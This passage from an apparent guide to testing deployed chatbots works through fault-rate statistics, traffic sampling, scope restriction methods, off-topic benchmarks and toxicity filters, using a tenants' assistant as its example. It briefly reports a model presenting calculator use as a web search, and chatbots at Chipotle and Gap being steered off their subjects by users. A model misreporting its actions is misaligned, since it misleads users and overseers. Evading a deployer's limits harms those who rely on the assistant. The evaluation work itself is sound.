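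Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make the same point about scale. Test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, so a model can behave well throughout a beta test and fail after launch, even if users ask the same kinds of question in both. To forecast risk at larger scales, they measured how likely each test query was to produce a failure and extrapolated from the queries most likely to fail. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method is useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and ChatGPT received 90,000 messages about every three seconds in 2025.

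Under the $3/n$ rule, the association has an advantage over the chatbot's provider because it sends fewer replies, not because its subject is narrow. A tax office whose assistant handled only tax questions for ten million people would lose much of that advantage. Even the association can't rule out rare faults by sampling. To be confident of no more than one fault in a given period, it needs three times as many fault-free tests as there are replies in that period. For a limit of one fault a month, it would need about 45,000 tests, which would take 1,500 hours to grade at two minutes each. For a limit of one fault a day at a billion replies a day, the provider would need three billion tests.

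People can also easily overstate $n$. Bouchard's 25,000 replies to the paired sentences came from repeating 78 pairs 320 times each. If every reply had been clean, dividing 3 by 25,000 would have given a limit of 0.012%. But the repeats mostly show how the model handles those 78 pairs, so for new prompts of the same kind, $n$ is closer to 78 and the limit is nearly 4%. Counting messages from one conversation separately causes the same problem. Eight messages from a tenant about one leak are closer to one test than to eight, so the association should draw conversations at random and count each as one test.

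Graders who miss faults also weaken the result. If they catch only 60% of faults, 3,000 clean tests count as 1,800, and the upper limit on the fault rate rises to 0.17%. The limit is much higher for small groups of tenants. If 60 of the 3,000 questions came from tenants writing in Polish, the test shows only that the fault rate for them is below 5%, so there could still be quite serious bias against them. The association would have to collect extra questions from these tenants to say more.

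Most real tests reveal at least one fault. One fault among $n$ replies raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$. Staff should fix the faults and run the same questions again, but they can't apply the $3/n$ rule to the second run, because they have adjusted the assistant to suit those questions. They need a new sample to calculate a new limit.

### Questions nobody has asked yet

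To screen for factual errors, staff also need to know the right answers. They might sort past questions into types, write a reference answer for each type, and reuse the list whenever the model or the handbook changes. The list covers only the types in the log, so the association needs to know how often tenants will ask about something else.

There is a simple estimate for this, which goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Let $n$ be the number of questions in the log and $N_1$ the number of types that appear in it exactly once. Then

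$$\text{chance that the next question is of an unseen type} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

Suppose a log of ten questions has four about boilers, three about arrears, and one each about mould, a lost key fob and a noisy pump. Three types appear once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next question is of a new type is 3/10, or 30%.

Questions already in the log can provide information about questions that are not, and the formal definition in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) helps explain why. If we take each question out of the log in turn and look for another of the same type among the rest, the questions with no match are those whose type appears only once. $N_1/n$ is therefore the share of questions that would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. The next tenant's question is in almost the same position, so $N_1/n$ also estimates the probability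 that its type is not in the log. On average, the estimate is off by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017).

Now suppose the association takes 2,000 logged questions from tenants and finds 30 types that appear only once. The chance that the next question is of an unseen type is about 1.5%. A log of 2,000 questions to the open twin might have 600 such types, which gives 30%. Both figures are rough, because the number of one-off types and the true share of unseen questions both vary from sample to sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives a general bound under which, with 2,000 questions, the true share has less than a 5% chance of exceeding its average across samples by four percentage points. That bound is loose when the estimate is 1.5%, but errors of this size would still leave a large gap between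 the two figures.

Suppose both systems answer every known type of question correctly and get half of the unseen ones wrong. The assistant would be wrong 0.75% of the time, or about four times a day, and the twin 15% of the time. The association's staff could read all 30 unusual questions in an afternoon and, for each one, either write a handbook page or decide to pass it to a housing officer. If the twin's testers did the same for their 600, the next 2,000 questions would still include several hundred more that they had not prepared for.

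These estimates depend on what counts as a type. OpenAI has published several classifications of ChatGPT messages, some much finer than others. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, describes one in which a language model sorts a million messages a month under 23 labels. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) used 53 categories of task, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) has 165 categories for work activities alone. With 23 labels and a million messages, probably no label appears just once, so the estimate would be zero, a useless guide to what an answer key would miss.

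For the tenants' assistant, testers can count two questions as the same type if the same handbook passage answers both. The open twin has no handbook, so two testers could sort its log into very different numbers of types. The comparison between 1.5% and 30% is fair only if the same people sort both logs into equally narrow types.

The 600 one-off types are invented, but the published figures make a high number plausible. In September 2026, according to Rijo, 28.1% of ChatGPT requests were for practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and questions about health. Another 21.4% were for help with writing, from translation to fiction. Images and other media made up 8.8%, and programming, maths and data analysis 4.6%. OpenAI reported in June that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English. The mix also differs by country. In Brazil and Colombia,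 more than one message in ten is about media, compared with 7.8% worldwide, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). To grade a random sample of this traffic for factual error, a tester would need people who can judge a Portuguese poem, a training plan and a tax question.

### Sampling the traffic of an open chatbot

Bouchard warns that a tester may not know the prompt population of a public chatbot, since its users send unexpected and hostile prompts. For such products, Bouchard recommends checking replies as they are generated. This is good advice, but a provider whose chatbot is already running can do more, because it has logs of users' prompts.

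OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company tests a new model on recent conversations. OpenAI strips out identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automatic graders then count the faults. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared its forecasts with what happened after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a fault that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies might have been forecast to occur 15 times.

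*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use real prompts that caused trouble in the past, with tests on ordinary conversations. Where the rate of a fault changed by at least half between models, the usual tests predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, which is about chance, while the tests on ordinary conversations predicted it in 12. The sample is small, and overall the tests on ordinary conversations did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the last model. Still, the comparison is good evidence that difficult prompts are a poor guide to how often things will go wrong in ordinary use.

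Once an open chatbot has users, its provider can sample the prompts they send, and outsiders can partly approximate that sample with public data. When the OpenAI team used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the company's own recent data.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a fault just below that threshold could happen about 12,500 times daily. The method also badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. This happened 21 times as often as Williams and colleagues had predicted. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can probably reduce.

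A grader can recognise most of the 20 faults in the study, such as banned sexual content or lying about the use of a tool, from the conversation itself. Checking whether a million answers on every subject are true is harder, because the grader would need to know the answers. The sample also left out traffic from business accounts and the API, and conversations with attached files. If the association's assistant ran on an OpenAI model, its tenants' messages would arrive through the API, so the company's forecast would not cover them. The association would have to replay its own logs. With 2,000 questions and a handbook to grade against, it could do so every time the provider changed the model.

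### When the calculations fail

Both the $3/n$ rule and the Good–Turing estimate assume that the test questions and the future questions are drawn independently at random from one fixed population. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) states this condition for Good–Turing. A deployer can violate it in several ordinary ways, and the formulas will still give precise-looking numbers.

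The most common way to get test questions is probably to have staff write them. A housing officer might write, "What is the target response time for an emergency repair?", while a tenant writes, "boiler off since sat got a baby here wot do i do". The officer knows which words are in the handbook and includes every detail that the assistant needs. If the assistant passes 3,000 questions like the officer's, the association can put an upper limit on the fault rate for officers' questions but not for tenants', however many more such questions it tests. Asking another language model to invent the questions has the same drawback.

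Staff-written questions are still useful for rare, serious cases, such as a smell of gas. They should supplement the random sample, and staff should report the results separately. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, a proposal that draws on work with an assistant for clinical research software, Zhou (2026) recommends test sets that reflect the tasks and people a product will serve. Zhou also suggests a shadow deployment, in which the model runs alongside the existing service and nobody acts on its output. The association could have staff keep answering tenants' web messages while the assistant drafted replies that no tenant saw. Six days of this would yield 3,000 real messages before launch. Tenants may write differently once they know a machine is reading, so the association would need another sample soon after opening.

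Those six days would also all fall in one week, and users' questions change over time. Few tenants ask about heating in July, and many ask about money in April, when rents go up. Use of open chatbots has changed much more. Rijo reported that between July 2024 and September 2026, writing fell from 34.1% of ChatGPT requests to 21.4%, and programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Requests about media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%, and the share of requests from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. A provider still testing with a sample from July 2024 would give programming, maths and data analysis about three times their present weight and include few requests about media.

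Individual users change how they use a model over time, too. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had doubled the number of tasks they had tried. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants began with a narrow set of uses and gradually raised more sensitive subjects, including their mental health. A test on messages from new users would therefore underestimate the share of questions where a bad answer does the most damage. Jones and colleagues note that beta-test data can reduce the mismatch between testers and real users but does not account for change over time.

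Restriction protects the association from only some of this. The scope statement limits what the assistant should answer, but tenants can still type anything, and one who got a good answer about rent may well come back with a question about benefits or a divorce. The association can use the Good–Turing idea to detect such changes. Each month, staff calculate the share of new questions that match no type in the existing log. If that share rises from 1.5% to 6%, the old test results no longer represent how people use the assistant, and staff should draw a new sample.

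Many users can also ask the same question at once. If a water main bursts, 400 tenants might ask about compensation in one evening, and if the assistant has that answer wrong, it will be wrong 400 times. One fault every two days was an average, so it doesn't limit how many faults can occur in one evening.

The assumption does not hold at all for hostile users, who look for inputs that make the model fail. Somebody who wants a screenshot of a landlord's chatbot insulting a tenant can try 200 wordings, keep the one that works and post it for others to copy. The fault rate on ordinary questions is almost no help in predicting whether this person will succeed, and a random sample of tenants' messages may not contain a single attack. Zhou wants testers to search for such attacks, add the ones that work to a permanent test set, and rerun that set whenever the model, the instructions or the documents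 change.

The association should keep these results separate from the others. Suppose it finds no faults in 3,000 random questions and 10 in a set of 200 attacks. Combining them gives a fault rate of 0.3%, which is wrong for both tenants and attackers. The rate for tenants asking their own questions is below 0.1%, while an attacker needs only one of the 10 attacks that worked.

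## Keeping the model to its permitted subjects

Suppose all 3,000 of the association's clean tests were about rent and repairs. They would put an upper limit of 0.1% on the assistant's fault rate for those subjects, but staff would learn nothing about its answers on benefits, divorce or medicine. The model can write fluently about all three, so a tenant who asks about them could get an untested answer on a landlord's official website. Drawing the tests at random from all tenants' messages would help only a little. If 5% of messages are out of scope, the sample would include only about 150, and staff would have no handbook passage to grade those answers against. Refusals are much easier to grade, because staff only have to check that the assistant gave its fallback reply.

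An answer outside the model's scope can be a fault even if it is true. Zhou describes an assistant that should only explain how to set up and use clinical research software. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, a correct answer could still breach regulations or professional norms.

Deployers sometimes lose control of which subjects a model will discuss. In March 2026, developers noticed that the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering chatbot would also answer complex coding questions and write Python, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* One developer connected it to a programming tool so that people could write software with it for free. This worked until Chipotle changed its system.

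A deployer can enforce the scope with instructions, a separate check on requests before they reach the model, further training, or a detector that reads the model's internal activity.

### Instructions in the system prompt

The cheapest method is to write the limits into the system prompt, the deployer's instructions that precede the user's message. This takes no training data, and staff can change the wording in minutes. It adds to running costs because the model has to process the extra text with every message. The association could start by pasting its scope statement into the prompt.

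The wording of the system prompt strongly affects how often a model refuses out-of-scope questions. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) split their system prompts into eight parts and added them one at a time. With the first part alone, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused 18% of plainly out-of-scope questions. With six parts it refused 85%, but with all eight only 71%. The largest jump, from 33% to 73%, came with the fifth part, which in the published prompt for a banking assistant contains rules against manipulation. Acceptance of permitted questions fell only from 99.5% to 96.3% between the first part and all eight. A deployer should therefore test each version of the instructions, since a longer one may be worse.

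### A classifier in front of the model

A separate classifier can sort messages before the main model receives them. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. A short call to a language model labels each message on-topic or off-topic, and only on-topic messages trigger a search of the documents. An on-topic question may still have no answer in the documents, so if the search finds nothing adequate, the main model has instructions to say so and direct the user to the support team.

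Calling a language model to check whether a message is on topic is easy to set up, but a small purpose-built classifier can be faster. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built one for Singapore's Government Technology Agency without any data from users. They used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, with each message either on or off the prompt's topic. The classifier reads both texts and estimates the probability that the message is off-topic. Each check took about 0.03 seconds on one modest graphics chip.

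On 17,201 invented pairs that they had held back, their best classifier had a recall of 0.99, meaning that it flagged 99% of the off-topic messages. Its precision was also 0.99, so 99% of the messages it flagged really were off-topic. GPT-4o with instructions alone had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.94. These look like small differences, but about half of the test messages were off-topic, and precision falls when off-topic messages are rare. With an even split, the rate of false alarms on permitted messages is

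$$f = \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

which gives about 1% for the classifier and 6.2% for GPT-4o. Suppose the association receives 500 messages a day, 25 of them out of scope. The classifier would stop nearly all 25 and wrongly refuse about five tenants. GPT-4o would stop 24 and wrongly refuse about 29, so more than half of its refusals would go to people with permitted questions.

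The classifier would probably make more errors than this on real tenants' messages, especially those in languages other than English, since Chua and colleagues worked mainly in English. The association could retrain the classifier on its own logs after opening.

The same classifier can stop many harmful requests without checking whether they are harmful. A request for help in frightening a neighbour is off-topic for a rent assistant, just as a request for a lasagne recipe is. When Chua and colleagues paired a public set of harmful requests with specialised system prompts, one of their classifiers flagged 99% as off-topic and another flagged 83%. The second had done better on the invented data, which is a reason not to choose a classifier on invented data alone. Chua and colleagues also point out that "off-topic" loses most of its meaning if the system prompt invites people to chat about anything,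 so the method offers little to the model's openly released counterpart.

Every user must wait for the check, including the great majority with permitted questions. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) makes this point about routers, which reject unsuitable queries and choose a system to handle each of the rest. The delay can be short. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a production check that took no more than about 61 milliseconds for 90% of calls. The check is fast partly because it rejects very long inputs without reading them, which affected 2.1% of traffic. A tenant who pasted in a long letter about her arrears might be refused only because of its length.

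### Training the model to refuse

A deployer with access to the weights, or to a provider's training service, can fine-tune the model (train it further) to refuse requests outside its permitted subjects. In the IBM Research study *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) usually used 2,048 permitted requests and 2,048 requests to refuse, though most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples.

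They compared several kinds of training. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a correct answer to each permitted request and "I cannot answer that" to the rest. Preference training shows it a better and a worse reply to the same request. A method called circuit breakers disrupts the model's internal representation of unwanted requests so that it cannot continue with a normal answer, and keeps its representation of permitted requests steady. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity without changing the model.

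In one experiment, researchers restricted a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to language tasks such as summarising and judging sentiment. The training examples of requests to refuse were all about maths and programming. The researchers then tested the model on those subjects and on other requests that were not in the training data.

| Method | Permitted requests refused | Maths and programming refused | Other unwanted requests refused |
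|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to refuse maths and programming, but worked less well than instructions alone on other unwanted requests. It worked much better in experiments with a wider variety of requests to refuse. The association could easily collect 128 out-of-scope messages, but they would need to cover many subjects. Circuit breakers worked better than fine-tuning with narrow data, but Yunis and colleagues found them hard to tune, and small changes in training length could change the results a lot.

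Lei and colleagues had less success. They trained two models on 2,000 examples from ten invented assistants, and Qwen-3 4B's refusal rate on plain out-of-scope questions fell from 60% to 3%. This is possibly because they wanted the model to learn to apply whatever scope it was given, whereas Yunis and colleagues trained for one fixed scope at a time. But with a fixed scope, the association has to repeat the training if it adds a subject such as parking permits or moves to a new model.

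### Reading the model's internal activity

The probe in the IBM study needed examples of both permitted and unwanted requests. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a detector that needs only permitted ones. A language model processes text through a series of layers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates each layer's activity into a long list of features, many of which people can interpret. For each message, they kept the ten strongest features at each layer, after removing features that are common in all kinds of text. They then counted which features tended to follow which from one layer to the next:

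$$P_k(a \to b) = \frac{n_k(a,b) + c}{n_k(a) + cF}$$

Here $n_k(a,b)$ is the number of permitted examples in which feature $a$ was active at layer $k-1$ and feature $b$ at layer $k$. $n_k(a)$ is the sum of those counts over all $b$, $F$ is the number of features, and $c$ is a constant that keeps unseen transitions from having zero probability. The detector averages $-\log P_k(a \to b)$ over the message's transitions and flags the message if the average is high, since that means its path through the model is unusual for the subject.

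On several datasets with broad topics, this approach was competitive with a strong method that requires fine-tuning. It did much worse with the smaller of two models on a dataset of 150 finely divided kinds of request, such as banking queries and login problems. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features that are too coarse to separate so many similar requests. That is a serious weakness for the association. Any of these methods could probably separate questions about rent from questions about recipes, but the association also has the harder job of separating a question about who pays for a repair from a request for legal advice about the same repair.

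Changing a model's internal activity can also produce refusals directly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, tested this on older models that take both pictures and text. In one test with school science questions, instructions alone made the models refuse at most 2.5% of out-of-scope questions, and fine-tuning made them refuse between 25.5% and 90.5%, depending on the model. When the researchers instead pushed the activity towards a pattern associated with refusal, one of the models refused 95%. The method needed only 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope examples. It also used a gate to switch the push off for permitted questions. The model refused 0.5% of those questions with the gate and 97% without it.

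All these detectors need access to the model's internals. The association rents its model through an API, so it could use the detectors only if it switched to an open-weights model or if the provider offered them as a service.

### OffTopicEval and its score

Lei and colleagues tested how well instructions alone keep a model to its subject. They wrote system prompts for 21 purpose-specific assistants, including a bank helper and a travel booking bot, and gave each one 50 permitted questions in English. ChatGPT-5 wrote these questions, and three people checked that they were in scope. Each assistant also received 3,351 plain out-of-scope questions from a collection of exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and law, along with disguised versions that kept the same content but looked like ordinary requests for that assistant.

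The score combines the acceptance rate $A$ on permitted questions with the average refusal rate $R$ on plain and disguised ones:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{plain}} + R_{\text{disguised}}}{2}, \qquad S = \frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

$S$ is the harmonic mean of $A$ and $R$, which stays close to the lower of the two. An assistant that answers everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses everything. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted 99.81% of permitted questions and refused 95.14% of plain and 95.24% of disguised out-of-scope ones, so

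$$R = \frac{95.14+95.24}{2} = 95.19, \qquad S = \frac{2 \times 99.81 \times 95.19}{99.81+95.19} \approx 97.45$$

For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 99.62%, 69.73% and 4.21%:

$$R = \frac{69.73+4.21}{2} = 36.97, \qquad S = \frac{2 \times 99.62 \times 36.97}{99.62+36.97} \approx 53.9$$

An ordinary average of $A$ and $R$ would have given Llama 68.3, which is high for a model that answered 96% of the disguised questions. The table shows results for six closed models, rounded to whole numbers.

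| Model | Permitted, accepted (%) | Plain, refused (%) | Disguised, refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 8 | 78 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97 | 99 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 98 | 63 | 89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65 | 98 | 93 | 77 |

Each company's flagship outscored its small model by 12 to 37 points, which matters because a deployer with a simple task will be tempted to use the cheaper model. The gap partly reflects age, since Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini belong to an earlier generation than their companies' flagships. Among open-weight models, size did not reliably predict scores. Qwen-3 scored 79.3 with 8 billion parameters and 77.8 with 235 billion, though the 1.7-billion-parameter version scored only 17.4.

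Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer the next. Lei and colleagues tested models acting as a human resources assistant. They first asked a disguised off-topic question that the models were likely to answer, then asked others in the same conversation. Llama's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% on plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% on disguised ones. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model still refused 99% of plain questions, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%. A cap on conversation length would limit how long someone could exploit such a failure.

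### How much traffic gets through

The benchmark score does not tell a deployer how many off-topic answers to expect, because that also depends on how often people go off the subject. Let $s$ be the share of queries that are out of scope and $r$ the share of those that the assistant refuses. The exposure, meaning the share of all traffic that the assistant answers outside its subject, is

$$E = s(1-r)$$

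If 5% of queries are out of scope, Claude Opus 4.1 would answer out-of-scope questions in $0.05 \times 0.0481$, or about 0.24%, of all queries, and Llama in $0.05 \times 0.6303$, or about 3.2%. At 500 messages a day, that is roughly one off-topic answer from Claude and 16 from Llama. Testing the models on more rent questions would not reduce either number.

These figures use the benchmark's average, which gives plain and disguised questions equal weight. Few tenants are likely to disguise a question. If none did, Llama's exposure would fall to 1.5% and Claude's would stay at about 0.24%. But most of what tenants ask will be much closer to rent than an exam question about anatomy is, and refusal rates may well be lower for questions nearer the boundary. The association should estimate both $s$ and $r$ from its own logs.

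A classifier in front of the model reduces the exposure further. If it stops 90% of out-of-scope queries and the model refuses 70% of the rest, only 3% of out-of-scope queries get an answer. But this assumes the classifier and the model make unrelated mistakes, and an out-of-scope question that looks like a repair request may get past both. Using both also blocks more permitted queries, since either can reject one by mistake.

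For the open twin, almost nothing is out of scope, so $s$ is close to zero and the formula gives a tiny exposure. But the provider still has to screen answers on every subject.

### Reminders and wrongly refused questions

Lei and colleagues found that a short reminder after the user's message could improve refusals without any training. One version told the model to return to its system prompt before responding. Another told it to restate the question in its simplest form, then decide whether to answer. The first raised Llama's score from 53.9 to 95.0, while its acceptance of permitted questions fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%. With GPT-5, the second raised the score from 89.0 to 92.2, and acceptance fell by less than a percentage point.

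Other models started refusing permitted questions. With the system-prompt reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused every plain out-of-scope question and 94% of disguised ones, but accepted only 57% of permitted questions, down from 97%. At the benchmark's rates and the association's 500 messages a day, the reminder would prevent about seven off-topic answers daily but cause Gemini to wrongly refuse about 190 more tenants' questions. With Llama, it would prevent about 14 off-topic answers and add six wrong refusals.

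The effect can also depend on language. The same reminder raised the Mistral model's acceptance of permitted questions from 73% to 80% in English but cut it from 67% to 19% in Hindi. A team that tested only in English would think the reminder had improved the assistant, even though the assistant now refused about four in five permitted questions from tenants writing in Hindi.

### Newer models and mixed requests

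Tests published in 2026 suggest that models now follow simple rules fairly reliably but still struggle when someone tries to get around the rules or when several apply at once. *Compass* (2026) used 5,920 queries to test whether models follow lists of what organisations in eight industries allow and forbid. The models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13% to 40% of prohibited requests written to get around the rules.

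*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers requests that mix permitted and forbidden parts, like that of a tenant who asks whether she can stop paying rent until the boiler works. Such requests seem common. Of 1,000 human-labelled cases from deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one policy, and these were about three times as likely to go wrong as the others.

Researchers built 900 test queries for 30 invented companies and tried them on nine models. On five of the models, the error rate was between 2.4% and 4.2% when each rule was tested separately, and between 15.9% and 49.3% when the same rules applied together. On mixed queries, where the chatbot should answer one part and leave out another, GPT-5.5 was wrong 13% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 21% and DeepSeek-V3.2 46%. In most failures, the chatbot either gave forbidden information or withheld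 what it should have provided, but not both. The researchers also tried 90 mixed requests on the public chatbots of three American municipalities, and 44 of the replies were wrong.

These queries are deliberately difficult, so the rates do not apply to ordinary traffic. Even for these queries, the rates may be too low, because the automatic grader missed 30% of the errors that people found.

A classifier that can only pass or block whole messages cannot solve this problem. If it blocks the boiler question, the tenant does not learn how to chase the repair, but if it passes the question, the model has to leave out the legal advice by itself. Liu and colleagues wrote notes for each query on what the reply must include and avoid. With these notes, the automatic grader agreed with people 80.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% when it had only the full list of policies. The association's rulings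 on borderline questions could serve as similar notes for its own testers.

### Whether harmless answers matter

Many off-topic answers harm nobody. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) calls the coding incident a minor embarrassment at most, and reserves the term "serious trust crisis" for failures over pricing, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. A law professor told Gizmodo that the activity had not meaningfully affected Chipotle's costs. Someone who gets a lasagne recipe from a landlord's website has arguably benefited slightly.

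Lei and colleagues reply that an assistant that answers a forbidden question, even harmlessly, has failed to keep within its limits, so nobody should trust it with more complicated rules. They treat such failures as a warning of costly ones, and cite Air Canada, which had to honour an offer its chatbot made. The example is a poor fit, because an airline's own offers are within its chatbot's scope. Their results also only partly support the idea that one kind of failure predicts another. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain off-topic questions but refused 78% of the disguised ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did almost the reverse.

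A better reason to worry is that the deployer cannot control which off-topic questions people ask. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that the startup Sierra apologised to the clothing company Gap after someone got Gap's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. An assistant that gives recipes may also tell a tenant which tablets to take for her chest pain, and nobody at the association has checked that answer.

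The association can still treat these cases differently. It could let the model give an occasional recipe if preventing this would mean turning away tenants with broken boilers. It could set a much stricter threshold for medical questions, legal disputes and benefits, because worried tenants are most likely to ask about those subjects and act on the replies.

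## Screening for toxic language

An assistant can stay on topic and still insult people. If a housing association's assistant made a remark about mould and people who live like pigs, a topic classifier would pass it because it concerns repairs. To stop such remarks, the association has to check the language of each reply before the tenant sees it.

### Scores and thresholds

The usual tool for screening toxic language is a classifier, a model that scores a piece of text for toxicity from 0 to 1. People first label many comments as toxic or acceptable, and the classifier learns which wording tends to go with each label. The best-known example is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day.

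Text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than text that scores 0.5. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, explain that the higher score means only that the classifier is more certain. Even that certainty depends on how common toxic text is. As Hartmann and colleagues note, Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores on a set of comments that was half toxic. Suppose a score $s$ gives the right probability for such a set, where the odds that the text is toxic are $s/(1-s)$. If only a share $\pi$ of a deployer's replies are toxic, those odds have to be multiplied by $\pi/(1-\pi)$, and the probability becomes

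$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

If one reply in 10,000 is toxic, a reply that a filter scores at 0.9 has a 0.09% chance of being toxic, and one scored at 0.99 has about a 1% chance. When toxic text is this rare, most of what a filter flags will be harmless.

The deployer chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks any text with a toxicity score above it. Raising the threshold means the filter blocks less harmless text but lets more toxic text through.

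*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective at two thresholds to screen prompts that people had typed into Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. At 0.7, the threshold that Jigsaw recommended, Perspective caught 2.7% of the toxic prompts. To reduce labelling, the researchers also used a threshold of about 0.04 and treated everything below it as harmless. In a trial, this missed only 1 of 48 toxic prompts, but people still had to read about 40% of all the prompts.

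### The tools in late 2026

Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February and is not offering direct help with moving to another service.

The tool had faults that a deployer should look for in any replacement. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would have missed an insult at the end of a long reply, and its published documentation didn't mention this limit. Jigsaw also retrained it without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. A deployer who kept the same threshold could therefore have ended up with a much looser filter.

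Several alternatives are still available. Detoxify is open-source and covers seven languages. Its developers trained it on Jigsaw's data, and they warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories, though the model behind its "latest" label may change. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma accept a written policy along with the text to be screened.

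OpenAI released an open-weight classifier of this last kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. An ordinary classifier isn't given the rules its labellers followed and has to infer them from labelled examples. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this model takes the deployer's policy as input along with the text, reasons about how the policy applies, and outputs both its verdict and its reasoning. The association could write a rule that replies must never blame a tenant's character for a repair problem. That rule would cover the remark about pigs, which contains no swear word, and staff could reword the rule the same day without retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for products with young users.

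A model that reads a policy needs more time and computing power than a classifier. For some subjects, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out text that might break a rule, and only then runs its internal policy-reading model. In some recent launches, this safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The association has no such collection of toxic replies, so the policy-reading model is probably its better choice. At 500 replies a day, the association can run the model on every one.

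### One million replies

At that rate, the assistant takes about five and a half years to send a million replies. Suppose 100 of them are toxic (all the counts and rates here are invented). A strict filter catches 90 and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the acceptable replies, or about 1,000. The software holds all 1,090 flagged replies for a housing officer, who reads about one every two days. At two minutes each, this takes about 36 hours of staff time over the whole period.

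The association can set a strict threshold because acceptable replies about rent and repairs rarely contain an offensive word. There will be exceptions, such as a reply to a tenant who wants a slur painted over on her front door. If the filter flags that reply, an officer reads it and sends it on, but the tenant may have to wait until morning. The automatic emergency message should therefore skip the filter. The scope statement allows tenants to swear, so the association should not block their messages for bad language.

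Suppose the openly released version sends a million replies, of which 1,000 are toxic. Another 20,000 are legitimate replies that quote or depict offensive language, such as dialogue for a novelist's bigoted character, an account of what Nazi propaganda said about Jews for a student, a translation of a threatening letter, or help sorting comments for a forum moderator. The same filter flags 40% of these legitimate replies, or 8,000, and 0.1% of the remaining 979,000, for a total of about 9,000 false alarms.

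The provider could loosen the filter by raising its threshold. Suppose the filter then wrongly flags only 5% of the quoting replies and 0.01% of the ordinary ones, but catches only half of the toxic replies.

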